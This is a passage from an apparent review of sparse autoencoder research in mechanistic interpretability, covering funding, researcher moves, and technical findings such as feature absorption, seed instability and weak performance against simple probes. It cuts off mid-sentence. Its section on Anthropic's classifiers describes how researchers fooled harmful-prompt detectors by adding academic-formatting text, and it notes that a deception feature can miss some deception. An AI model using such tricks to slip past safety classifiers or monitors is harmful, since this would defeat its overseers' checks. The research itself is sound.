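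In 2024, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published a series of short notes on autoencoder experiments that "didn't meet our bar for a full paper". In one, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda used a dictionary to break steering vectors down into features. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. In GPT-2 XL, a single anger feature worked better than an existing anger vector. Results for a wedding vector were mixed, and the version rebuilt from features steered slightly worse than the original. The notes indicate where the team's time was going but don't give the team's size.

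### People who changed groups

Researchers moved between the groups that had developed the method separately. Hoagy Cunningham was the first author of the Pythia preprint in September 2023, when he and his colleagues were working outside the large laboratories. By April 2024 he was at Anthropic, where he helped write the reviews of other groups' research in the team's notes, and in May he co-authored the Sonnet paper.

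Callum McDougall wrote coding tutorials that the ICML organisers credited with helping beginners enter the field. He then co-authored the Sonnet paper, and by December 2025 he was the first author of Google DeepMind's paper on Gemma Scope 2. Lee Sharkey, who had led Conjecture's first report, was at Goodfire by June 2025.

Researchers who move between groups take practical knowledge with them, including knowledge of failed experiments that nobody writes up. Their moves also make the groups less independent. When the Pythia team and Anthropic agreed in October 2023, their agreement was useful evidence because they had worked separately. By the following spring, the first author of one study worked for the organisation behind the other, so later agreement between them would have been weaker evidence.

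### Compute, training places and grants

Outsiders can't calculate how much compute the largest dictionaries took to train. That depends on the number of features, the number of training steps and the length of the activation vector, and that length is secret for both Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues withheld Sonnet's size, citing safety and competition, and also left the units off some of their plots. Google DeepMind and Joseph Bloom published enough figures for outsiders to estimate the compute behind their open releases.

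Training programmes offered more places than the field had permanent jobs. MATS took about 90 trainees and 40 mentors in summer 2024, its widest selection of mentors up to then. The trainees spent ten weeks doing research in Berkeley. Their work covered AI safety in general, including model evaluation, governance, and the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. Nanda's usual intake of about eight trainees would be less than a tenth of such a cohort. Most places had nothing to do with autoencoders, so any large influence MATS had on their spread came from what a few mentors chose to teach.

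Some charitable money went directly to work on autoencoders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund's grant to Neuronpedia. Other funding requests covered interpretability more broadly. For example, the organisers of a workshop on interpreting vision models sought support on the funding site Manifund (*The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*). The ICML workshop's prizes, which totalled $1,750, were open to any kind of mechanistic interpretability.

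### Goodfire

Much larger sums went to Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up that sells interpretability tools. According to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*, it began in June 2024 as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. It raised money three times in the next 20 months.

| Date | Amount | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners and others |
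| April 2025 | $50 million | Led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic and others |
| February 2026 | $150 million | Led by B Capital, with Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt and others |

Goodfire's rounds add up to $207 million, slightly less than the "$209M+" that Longterm Wiki gives. The last round valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

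Goodfire and its backers presented the funding as money for interpretability in general. When Goodfire announced the first round, the Lightspeed partner Nnamdi Iregbulem said that "interpretability is emerging as a crucial building block in AI". Goodfire planned to use the second round to expand its research and develop its platform, Ember, with customers, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* described the problem as frontier models that behave unpredictably and that scientists don't understand well.

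Goodfire's early work involved autoencoders and included an online interface for steering a Llama model with dictionary features. But the company raised only $7 million of its $207 million in 2024, when enthusiasm for the method was at its height. The April 2025 round came shortly after Google DeepMind's team announced that it was moving away from autoencoders, and Goodfire had withdrawn its steering interface by the time of its largest round. The publicity of 2024 may have attracted investors, but most of their money funded the company's later work.

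Its later work included using interpretability while training models, which the company calls "intentional design". Longterm Wiki reports a significant debate among AI safety researchers over whether this undermines interpretability as an independent check on a model. Dario Amodei had raised the same concern in April 2025, when he advised developers against optimising models on their own features.

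The company also funds at least one alternative to the method, Sharkey's work on splitting up a model's parameters. Some of the money that followed the excitement over dictionary learning has therefore supported other ideas.

### The argument over opportunity cost

Concentrating on one method means giving up whatever the same people would have found by doing something else. Counts of papers or jobs can't measure that, so both sides rely on indirect evidence.

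Critics such as Potts mostly cite comparisons between methods. If a difference in means steers a model better than an autoencoder feature does, then training dictionaries achieved little for that purpose, and researchers could have put the effort into other methods. The ICML call for papers had already asked for such comparisons before 2025, seeking cases where mechanistic interpretability "wins in a 'fair fight'" against strong methods of other kinds, such as fine-tuning. Nanda was an organiser, as was Atticus Geiger, who had developed distributed alignment search, one of the alternatives.

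The other side gives more weight to what the method might reveal. Nanda argued that a possible game changer justifies a lot of effort. Adrià Garriga-Alonso accepts that the bubble has burst, but in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* he calls the reaction "an overcorrection". People had told him that autoencoders don't work and implied that he should move to something else. He still finds them exciting as a way to discover the units a model thinks with, and a poor score on a steering benchmark doesn't show whether they can do that.

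Tom Henighan's comparison of superposition to caloric theory offers a further defence, though he made it in April 2024, before the criticism became widespread. Caloric theory was wrong, but it led to Carnot's cycle and to a correction of Newton's calculation of the speed of sound that stood for almost a century. Henighan added that the field's central challenge would be to design experiments that could prove its theories wrong.

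The example shows that a mistaken theory can produce lasting results. But concentrating on such a theory is justified only if it produces more than its rivals, and a single success picked with hindsight can't establish that.

Some of the disagreement comes from different goals. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four things that people ask of an autoencoder:

- whether it recovers the structure it is supposed to find
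- whether people can describe its features accurately
- whether the features reflect what the model really computes
- whether they help with a practical task

Success at one use of sparse autoencoders doesn't imply success at another. A feature can be useful for changing a model's behaviour even if the account of how it works is wrong. So if autoencoders do worse than other methods on a benchmark, that is good evidence against using them for that task, but much weaker evidence against using them to look for concepts nobody expected. Likewise, a list of surprising features doesn't show that a dictionary is useful for anything else.

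The size of the field limits how large the over-investment can have been. If the whole field had about 50 full-time positions in April 2024, then at most about 50 salaried specialists, plus an unknown number of students, were working on autoencoders at the time. That is a small workforce by the standards of the AI industry, so a few dozen people choosing the same method could leave hardly anyone working on the alternatives.

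The order of the work is easier to criticise than the amount. Templeton and colleagues compared clamping with a simpler method in only seven cases, and the large comparison by Wu and colleagues didn't appear until 2025. By then, several groups had published training recipes that improved on one another's reconstruction scores. Testing a promising method requires a few well-equipped teams trying hard to find where it fails, and they can do this before many groups start refining it.

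Wu and colleagues took their features from Gemma Scope. Without that expensive release, they would have had to train dictionaries themselves before they could show how poorly the features worked for steering a model, so some of the investment in dictionaries paid for evidence against the method. But Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024, and the simpler methods needed only cheap labelled examples, so other groups with access to the same dictionaries could have made the comparison that autumn.

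By 2026 the dispute had widened beyond autoencoders. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the third workshop to encourage debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". Broadly, pragmatists judge interpretability by what it achieves on practical tasks, while the ambitious camp wants to reverse-engineer the model. The hope of doing so had made a complete dictionary seem worth so much effort.

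## Warning signs about what the features are

A complete list of features is worth compiling only if the features are units that the model itself computes with. Nobody had settled whether this was true when Anthropic and OpenAI scaled the method to commercial models in May and June 2024. Researchers already had some reasons for doubt, and they found more over the following year.

### Errors that do more damage than their size suggests

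On 29 March 2024, almost eight weeks before the Sonnet paper, Gurnee published *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, which compared two ways of replacing an activation x in GPT-2 small. He replaced x either with its reconstruction x′ from one of Joseph Bloom's dictionaries or with a random point as far from x as x′ is. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence, depending on the layer.

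Shrinkage didn't explain the gap. Errors that build up over a passage didn't either, because the gap remained when Gurnee disturbed a single token. On many tokens the reconstruction did about as much damage as a typical random point, but on others it did far more. Gurnee took this to mean that the dictionaries make systematic errors, and that lowering the reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful.

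A random point may be too lenient a standard, however. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, so a random disturbance may largely miss what later layers read. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore disturbed x along the difference between two other real activations, x₁ and x₂. If activations are sums of feature directions, so is this difference:

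x₁ − x₂ = Σ (strength in x₁ − strength in x₂) × direction

Disturbances of this kind generally changed the model's predictions about as much as the dictionary's errors did, though the match varied considerably between layers. This makes the errors look ordinary, but it also suggests that the part of the activation a dictionary misses contains things the model uses.

The stricter standard also weakens a result that had favoured the method. In April 2024, Anthropic found that changing a feature's strength affected a small model more than a random disturbance of similar size. When Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along feature directions, the effect was larger than that of the realistic disturbance for some dictionaries and smaller for others. Directions from sparser dictionaries had larger effects. To the researchers' surprise, directions from the dictionaries that Braun and colleagues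 had trained on the model's predictions did not have larger effects than those from other dictionaries.

In October, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what the errors consist of, using Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They fitted a table of weights B that predicts the error from the activation, which splits the error into two parts:

x − x′ = Bx + r

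A linear function of the activation x, written Bx, accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the reconstruction errors, depending on the dictionary. If B were only undoing shrinkage, Bx would point in the same direction as x, and it didn't. The dictionaries must therefore be failing consistently on some of the same directions.

In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the predictable part shrank as the dictionaries grew, which is consistent with it containing features that larger dictionaries learn. The remainder stayed about the same size at a given L0. New autoencoders trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and those trained on the remainder left 59%. Features from the remainder also had description scores about five points lower. A stronger search for the active features barely reduced the remainder, which contributed to the rise in the model's loss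 in proportion to its size.

This is consistent with the constant term in OpenAI's scaling formula, which no increase in dictionary size removes. Olah had used "dark matter" for features too rare to find, but some of the missing activation may not consist of such features. The evidence for that is modest, since the two parts differed by only a few points in these tests and the remainder shrank somewhat at other layers. Engels and colleagues suggested adding a dense linear term to the autoencoder. Some of the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 have a similar term, but a linear term is designed to capture the predictable part and would not obviously help with the remainder.

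### Features that miss cases they should catch

A feature can look right on every text where it fires and still fail to fire on some texts where it should. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a systematic cause of this in a spelling task. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then a new word such as "dog", and the model had to supply the D. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the word itself, then looked in each dictionary for the feature that best matched the probe. None of the Gemma Scope dictionaries did as well as the probes.

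In one dictionary at layer 3, feature 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on several S-words but not on "short". Feature 1085 fires on "short" in its various spellings. Its direction aligns only about a fifth as closely with the S probe as feature 6510's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

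Chanin and colleagues checked that the model uses this contribution. On "short", removing feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature. After they deleted the part of the feature's direction that lies along the probe, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature had replaced the more general one, an effect the group called feature absorption.

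They also proved that the sparsity penalty rewards this. Let s be the true direction for "starts with S" and w the one for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The word "short" always comes with its first letter, so its activation is s + w, while another S-word gives just s. Take two learned features whose weights depend on a number δ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption):

| Feature | Encoder weights | Direction |
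|---|---|---|
| General | s − δw | s |
| Specific | w | w + δs |

On another S-word, the strengths are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. On "short", they are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the strengths sum to 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at full absorption, when the general feature does not activate. The proof allows the specific feature's direction to be longer than 1. If training fixes the length at 1, as the 2023 recipe did, the sum falls from 2 to √2 rather than to 1, so absorption still lowers the penalty.

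A toy model behaved as the proof predicts. An autoencoder recovered all four true features when they were independent, but absorption occurred when one feature (the specific one) could appear only together with another (the general one). If the specific feature sometimes appeared without the general one, or if the general feature's strength varied, the general feature still fired alongside the specific one, but more weakly than it should have.

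The group found absorption in every dictionary it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measured rate is probably too low, because the method misses cases where several features share the absorbed concept. The method also doesn't work past layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token.

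These results are a particular problem for monitoring. Pages like those on Neuronpedia show where a feature fires, but not where it should have fired and didn't. A feature for deception could have convincing examples and still miss any kind of deception that has its own narrower feature.

Chanin and colleagues described absorption only after the Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries had come out. An early case may have appeared in 2023, when Anthropic's Arabic-script feature didn't fire on the prefix "al-" and other features did. Anthropic's team didn't run a test that could confirm it.

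### Nested dictionaries as a repair

The Matryoshka recipe was the most successful response to absorption. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, each of its nested dictionaries, with sizes m₁ < m₂ < m₃ and so on, must rebuild the activation from its own features alone:

x′(m) = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the feature for "starts with S", and the feature for "short" appears only at a larger size. If the "starts with S" feature didn't activate on "short", the smallest dictionary couldn't represent the word's first letter, and its error would rise. In an ordinary dictionary the error wouldn't rise, because the "short" feature would also represent the first letter.

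The design encourages early features to be general and later ones to specialise, which reduces absorption when true features form a hierarchy, according to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). The benchmark results support this, but the protection is incomplete, because if a general feature and a specific one both enter at the same dictionary size, no smaller dictionary depends on the general feature continuing to fire.

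### No single right size

Bricken and colleagues had hoped that feature splitting was only a matter of resolution. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger hope that some dictionary would contain a unique and complete list of indivisible units. Sharkey, Bloom and Nanda were co-authors, so this criticism came from people who had helped build and spread the method.

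"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by moving features one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method called stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had something similar, so the same information was counted twice. The tests used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two from Gemma Scope.

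Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that fires on "make sure". Adding such features to the smallest dictionary usually improved it, so it had been missing some information entirely. Other features in the larger dictionary each resembled several in the smallest, which suggested that they were combinations of those features.

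To see whether features could be divided, the group trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary instead of on activations. This meta-SAE, an idea they had first described in a 2024 forum post, had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

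The pieces were often meaningful. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, GPT-4o mini correctly picked that feature's description from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which supports the idea that large dictionaries partly learn combinations of what small ones learn.

The sparsity penalty encourages features that combine concepts. For example, it can favour one feature for "the" in physics text over separate features for "the" and for physics.

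GPT-2 may still have a unit for Einstein. Its direction could lie near those for scientists and Germans because they call for similar predictions, which is how Bricken and colleagues explained clusters of features in 2023. The meta-SAE also left about 45% of the variance in the feature directions unexplained, and some of that could be specific to Einstein. The stitching result is harder to explain away, at least for small dictionaries, but Leask and colleagues didn't study any as large as Sonnet's. They weren't sure that canonical units exist, and advised researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

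### Different seeds, different features

An autoencoder starts from random weights, which ideally wouldn't affect the features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. With a dictionary of 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found similar disagreement in three language models, with two training datasets and several autoencoder designs.

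The features learned by the 2023 recipe, with its L1 penalty, depended less on chance than those learned by TopK, even when the two were equally sparse. TopK had reconstructed activations better, so comparing recipes on reconstruction and sparsity had favoured the one with less stable features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations and shouldn't be read as a list of the features the model really uses.

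Researchers had done little to check whether different dictionaries learned the same features before they scaled the method. In 2022, Conjecture noticed that dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed, but attributed this to unfinished training. In May 2024, Braun and colleagues compared two seeds at three layers of GPT-2 small and reported that their training runs were robust. Similar scores wouldn't have been enough to show that the features were the same, since two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well with different features.

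Later work makes the disagreement look less damaging. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear under another seed. The stable features were mostly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving predictions. The unstable ones fired rarely, mostly on surface patterns in the text, and had little effect individually. A count like Paulo and Belrose's gives every feature equal weight, so it exaggerates how much of the useful content changes between runs.

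Although individual unstable features differed between runs, each run placed them as a group in roughly the same smaller region of activation space. An individual unstable feature may therefore be arbitrary, even if the region is a property of the model, much as two people can draw axes at different angles on the same flat sheet of paper.

Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable dictionaries by pooling distinct features from several runs, without losing explained variance. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting dictionaries alone keeps the early features general but doesn't guarantee that different runs, or runs at different sparsity levels, will find the same ones.

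### Concepts arranged in a circle

Even a perfectly stable dictionary would give a strange picture of a concept that takes more than one direction to represent. Bricken and colleagues had allowed for such concepts in October 2023, and in May 2024 Joshua Engels, Wes Gurnee, Max Tegmark and two co-authors reported actual cases. In one, as Leask and colleagues describe it, the combined output of a cluster of features in a GPT-2 dictionary forms a cycle on the names of weekdays. Engels's group also found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models.

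In an idealised version, the seven days of the week sit at equal distances around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, in a plane within the activation space. Moving three days ahead means turning by about 154 degrees, and going past Sunday needs no special rule. A dictionary could give each day its own feature. It would then reconstruct every activation exactly with one active feature, and each feature's description would be easy to write and score highly. But no single description would mention that the days form a cycle, which a model would need for arithmetic on dates. A researcher could recover the cycle only by studying the seven directions together.

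The GPT-2 case shows that separate features can hide a larger structure, but also that a dictionary can help researchers find one. Weekdays and months are unusual in being cyclical, and a few cases don't establish how common such structures are. In 2024, Róbert Csordás, Christopher Potts and colleagues found a different kind of exception in small recurrent networks, which had onion-like layered representations that don't fit into any linear subspace. Those networks worked on synthetic data, so it is unclear whether large transformers do anything similar.

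### Networks with random weights

If a dictionary describes what a network has learned, it should look different for a network that has learned nothing. In January 2025, Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. For comparison, they also fed a trained model random noise in place of its usual representation of each token.

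Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each dictionary, then used the descriptions to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other passages. Features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, and both did far better than the noise version. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar.

Anthropic had run a version of this test with shuffled weights in 2023, seven months before the Sonnet paper, and concluded that most of its features belonged to the trained model. The two studies differ less than their conclusions do.

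| | Anthropic, 2023 | Heap and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | One-layer transformer | Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters |
| Activations | MLP layer | Residual stream at many layers |
| Random version | Trained weights in shuffled order | New random weights, or the weights from before training |
| Description scores | Median higher for the random version | Similar |
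| What differed | Effects on the output | Variety of tokens on which features fire |

In both studies, scores based on where a feature fires failed to distinguish a trained network from a random one. Using a different method, Heap and colleagues also found the single-token tendency that Anthropic had seen. Features in the random models concentrated on one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the trained models responded to more varied tokens in later layers. The 2025 result therefore extends the 2023 warning to much larger models without contradicting Anthropic's tests of output.

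Text may already have the kind of structure that an autoencoder is trained to find. Suppose each input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of a few directions, with the same coefficients z. An autoencoder can recover this structure even though the network has computed nothing of interest. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy examples that random non-linear networks might strengthen this structure, but they didn't settle which effect matters more.

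### Whether everything a model knows has a direction

In August 2024, Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team who was writing for himself, questioned whether a large enough dictionary could fully describe a model. He accepted the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent some features as directions. He doubted the strong version, that models represent everything as directions and that people can understand each one on its own. A dictionary could be complete only if the strong version were true, so a plan to list every feature and check each for danger depends on it. Engels and colleagues cite Smith for the point that the evidence supports only the weak version.

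One of his examples was the counter in a program's loop, which has a definite job but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A network could have directions like this, and nobody would understand them by reading texts on which they fire. He had seen a milder case in small Pythia models, where features that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical task seemed to represent something narrower on the texts that activated them most strongly.

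Smith also doubted that a model must have a feature for every fact it can state. A chess program could always move its knights correctly through a collection of habits, without representing the rule. Olah's estimate that at least a hundred times more features remained to be found relied on the opposite assumption. If Smith is right, some of those features may not exist, and the estimate is too high.

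His case was mostly conceptual, and later experiments have had mixed results. Circular representations count against the stronger claim, and so does the part of the reconstruction error that larger dictionaries don't reduce. However, Engels and colleagues reasoned that if an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, a weighted sum of its numbers should predict its squared length. The prediction was almost perfect for the activations they tested. This is indirect evidence that directions account for most of an activation, but the test doesn't measure whether people can understand those directions.

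Smith worked on sparse autoencoders himself and thought they could be useful even if only some of a model's concepts were directions, since that is enough for a researcher who wants a feature for a particular purpose. But certifying that a model has no dangerous knowledge requires all of its concepts to be directions, because knowledge without its own direction would not appear in the catalogue of features.

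## Warning signs about usefulness against simpler methods

Lewis Smith pointed out that a dictionary might miss many of a model's concepts and still be good enough for a particular job. Researchers can test this without settling what the features really are, by comparing a sparse autoencoder with a simpler method on a task with a measurable result, such as recognising harmful requests. The comparison is only fair if they put as much effort into the simpler method as into the autoencoder.

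In the first papers, researchers were looking for a better unit than the neuron, so they compared features with neurons, random directions and methods that need no labels, such as PCA, mainly on how easy each was to describe. Linear probes didn't look like competitors because they need labels. Later papers mostly compared reconstruction scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) attributed this to the lack of a list of true features to check against.

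In an early forum post, *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, a researcher trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using two small Pythia models. The classifiers did consistently worse with an autoencoder's features than with the original activations, and the researcher wondered whether the result was a mistake.

### Removing a cue from a classifier

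The most encouraging practical result of 2024 came in March. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained dictionaries at every layer of Pythia-70M and treated the features as parts of the model's computation. They estimated the effect of each feature on some measure m of the model's output:

effect = m(with the feature set to its value on a second input) − m(normal run)

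For a sentence that begins "The teacher", m could be the gap between the log probabilities of "are" and "is", and the second input would begin "The teachers". The features with the largest effects, and the connections between them, form a circuit. On grammar tasks like this one, circuits with fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison favours the dictionaries because their circuits could also include reconstruction errors, each of which is a whole vector rather than a single number.

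The team then used a circuit to repair a classifier. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels fit either profession or gender. The researchers read all 67 features in the classifier's circuit and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, where the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender only about 50% of the time.

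| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

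The team could not interpret the neurons well enough to pick out the irrelevant ones, so they used the balanced labels to help choose them. The neurons still did much worse than the features. The concept bottleneck, a classifier whose only input is how closely each text matches a list of chosen concepts, was a stronger baseline.

The experiment covered one very small model and one dataset, and the task later turned out to be easier than it looked. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. In a 2025 discussion, Marks said this made him less confident that the method would work on subtler cues. He still thought almost no other technique could remove a cue without labelled examples that distinguish it from the intended cue.

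### Comparisons with supervised directions

In a May 2024 preprint, Makelov and colleagues wanted to find out how well a dictionary could possibly do on a task. They gave GPT-2 small the indirect-object task that Cunningham and colleagues had also used. They labelled each sentence with the three properties that matter for this task: the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They then used the labels to build a supervised dictionary, with features for the value of each property.

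The team compared autoencoders against this dictionary in three tests. The first replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions to see whether the model could still do the task. The second measured how many features they had to change to make the model behave as if the sentence contained a different name. The third checked whether a feature's meaning matched its effect. The second test ignored what the features meant and allowed a different choice of features for every sentence, so an autoencoder wasn't penalized for dividing up the task in an unexpected way.

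The autoencoders found interpretable features but controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary. Those trained only on sentences from the task needed fewer edits than those trained on general text. If one relevant property had a slightly stronger signal than another, the autoencoders tended to learn only the stronger one. They also split properties with only two possible values into many features with no clear meaning. The researchers reproduced both faults in toy models, which suggests they aren't specific to this task.

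In September 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger complained in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* that researchers had put more effort into scaling autoencoders than into evaluating them. They tested whether features separate two related facts, a city's country and its continent. If they do, setting the country features for Paris to their values for Tokyo should change the model's answer for the country to Japan but leave its answer for the continent as Europe.

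They used 40 cities that GPT-2 small knows, which gave 3,200 possible swaps. For each dictionary, they trained a filter to choose which features to swap. The score is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the other. An edit that does nothing scores at least 50% because it preserves the other fact. The table gives the scores for changing the country and keeping the continent.

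| Units swapped | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 94% | 94% |
| Neurons | 71% | 73% |
| OpenAI's dictionary | 73% | 70% |
| Joseph Bloom's dictionary | 43% | 64% |
| Braun and colleagues' two dictionaries | 54% and 59% | 44% and 44% |

Only OpenAI's dictionary, a TopK design, performed about as well as the neurons. Reconstruction error was part of the problem. The model got only about half of the countries and continents right when its layer 1 activations were replaced with reconstructions from Bloom's dictionary, with no other edits.

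Distributed alignment search trained on labelled swaps from this task, so its score is a ceiling rather than a fair target for a general-purpose dictionary. The score does show that the model stores the two facts along separate directions, which a good dictionary could in principle find. The comparison with neurons is more damaging, because dictionaries were meant to improve on neurons. But that comparison covers only 40 cities and an old, small model, and the best dictionary did better than the older designs.

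### Removing dangerous knowledge

Anthropic hoped to remove dangerous subjects from models. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, October 2024) tested this idea on two small Gemma chat models, using the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy dataset, a multiple-choice test that stands in for dangerous knowledge.

In one unlearning study, changing a single biology-related feature could make a model fail some biology questions with minimal side effects on other subjects. Setting features to zero didn't work, so the researchers had to push them to negative values. To cover several topics, they had to change several features at once, which caused side effects at least as large as those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing fine-tuning method. They concluded that either the dictionaries or the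 method of editing features would have to improve before the approach could compete.

Researchers have kept trying to use sparse autoencoders for unlearning. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports success, judging by its title, with a conditional form of clamping. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) proposes unlearning with a contrastive kind of autoencoder. These methods may narrow the gap with simpler ones, but a model that gets questions wrong hasn't necessarily lost the knowledge. Pushing a direction to a negative value could be blocking the answer.

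### Anthropic's classifiers

Also in October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, compared features with raw activations for telling harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the work as a preliminary lab-meeting report. Using an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, they trained classifiers on machine-written prompts and tested them on several other sets. They also included extra biology text in the dictionaries' training data.

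Features did about as well as raw activations on the machine-written prompts, or slightly better, as long as the classifier used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. Raw activations did slightly better on a set called "human". Features had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or into encodings such as base64, where the feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. AxBench also used AUC to measure detection, and guessing gives 0.5.

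The team also used features to find a flaw in the training data. One feature that fired on instructions about academic formatting counted strongly towards "harmless", because such instructions happened to appear mostly in harmless prompts. The team fooled both classifiers, including the one that didn't use features, by adding similar text to harmful prompts. The attack they found using raw activations was much less effective.

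The researchers were cautious about recommending features because they add a lot of complexity and raw activations remained a strong baseline. A classifier trained only on the reconstruction error also did about as well as the others. The researchers suspected this was because shrinkage leaves a little of every feature in the error.

The comparison had a weakness that mattered later. The team treated raw activations like features, taking the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt. This makes sense for features but not for the coordinates of the residual stream.

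### Probes on 113 datasets

By February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two studies in which autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task, the ones on cities and on dangerous biology. Successes were also few, and each examined a single example. The team therefore collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a tweet is happy, or whether one sentence follows from another. They hoped to find an advantage for autoencoders where labels were scarce or unreliable, because a probe that can only use a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

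For each task, the team took the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and passed it through dictionaries from Gemma Scope. They fitted a classifier to the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines were five standard methods that used the activation directly, including logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe. The team also repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with dictionaries from Llama Scope.

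Reporting the best test score among many methods rewards luck. The researchers instead chose one method for each task based on results on separate validation data, and compared performance with and without autoencoder probes among the options. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, autoencoder probes had initially seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but only when the researchers picked the winner by test score.

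With plenty of balanced data, the imagined user chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, with very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no", or with up to half the labels flipped. On eight datasets where the test data differed in kind from the training data, they often did worse than logistic regression. Across eight autoencoder training recipes, from the 2023 ReLU design to Matryoshka, probe performance trended slightly upward, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

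A feature whose description mentioned living rooms but not English detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC on French translations was only 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

The team also revisited Anthropic's idea of pooling features over a whole prompt. On 60 of the datasets, this raised the share of tasks that autoencoder probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The researchers then gave the baseline a sensible way to use the whole prompt too:

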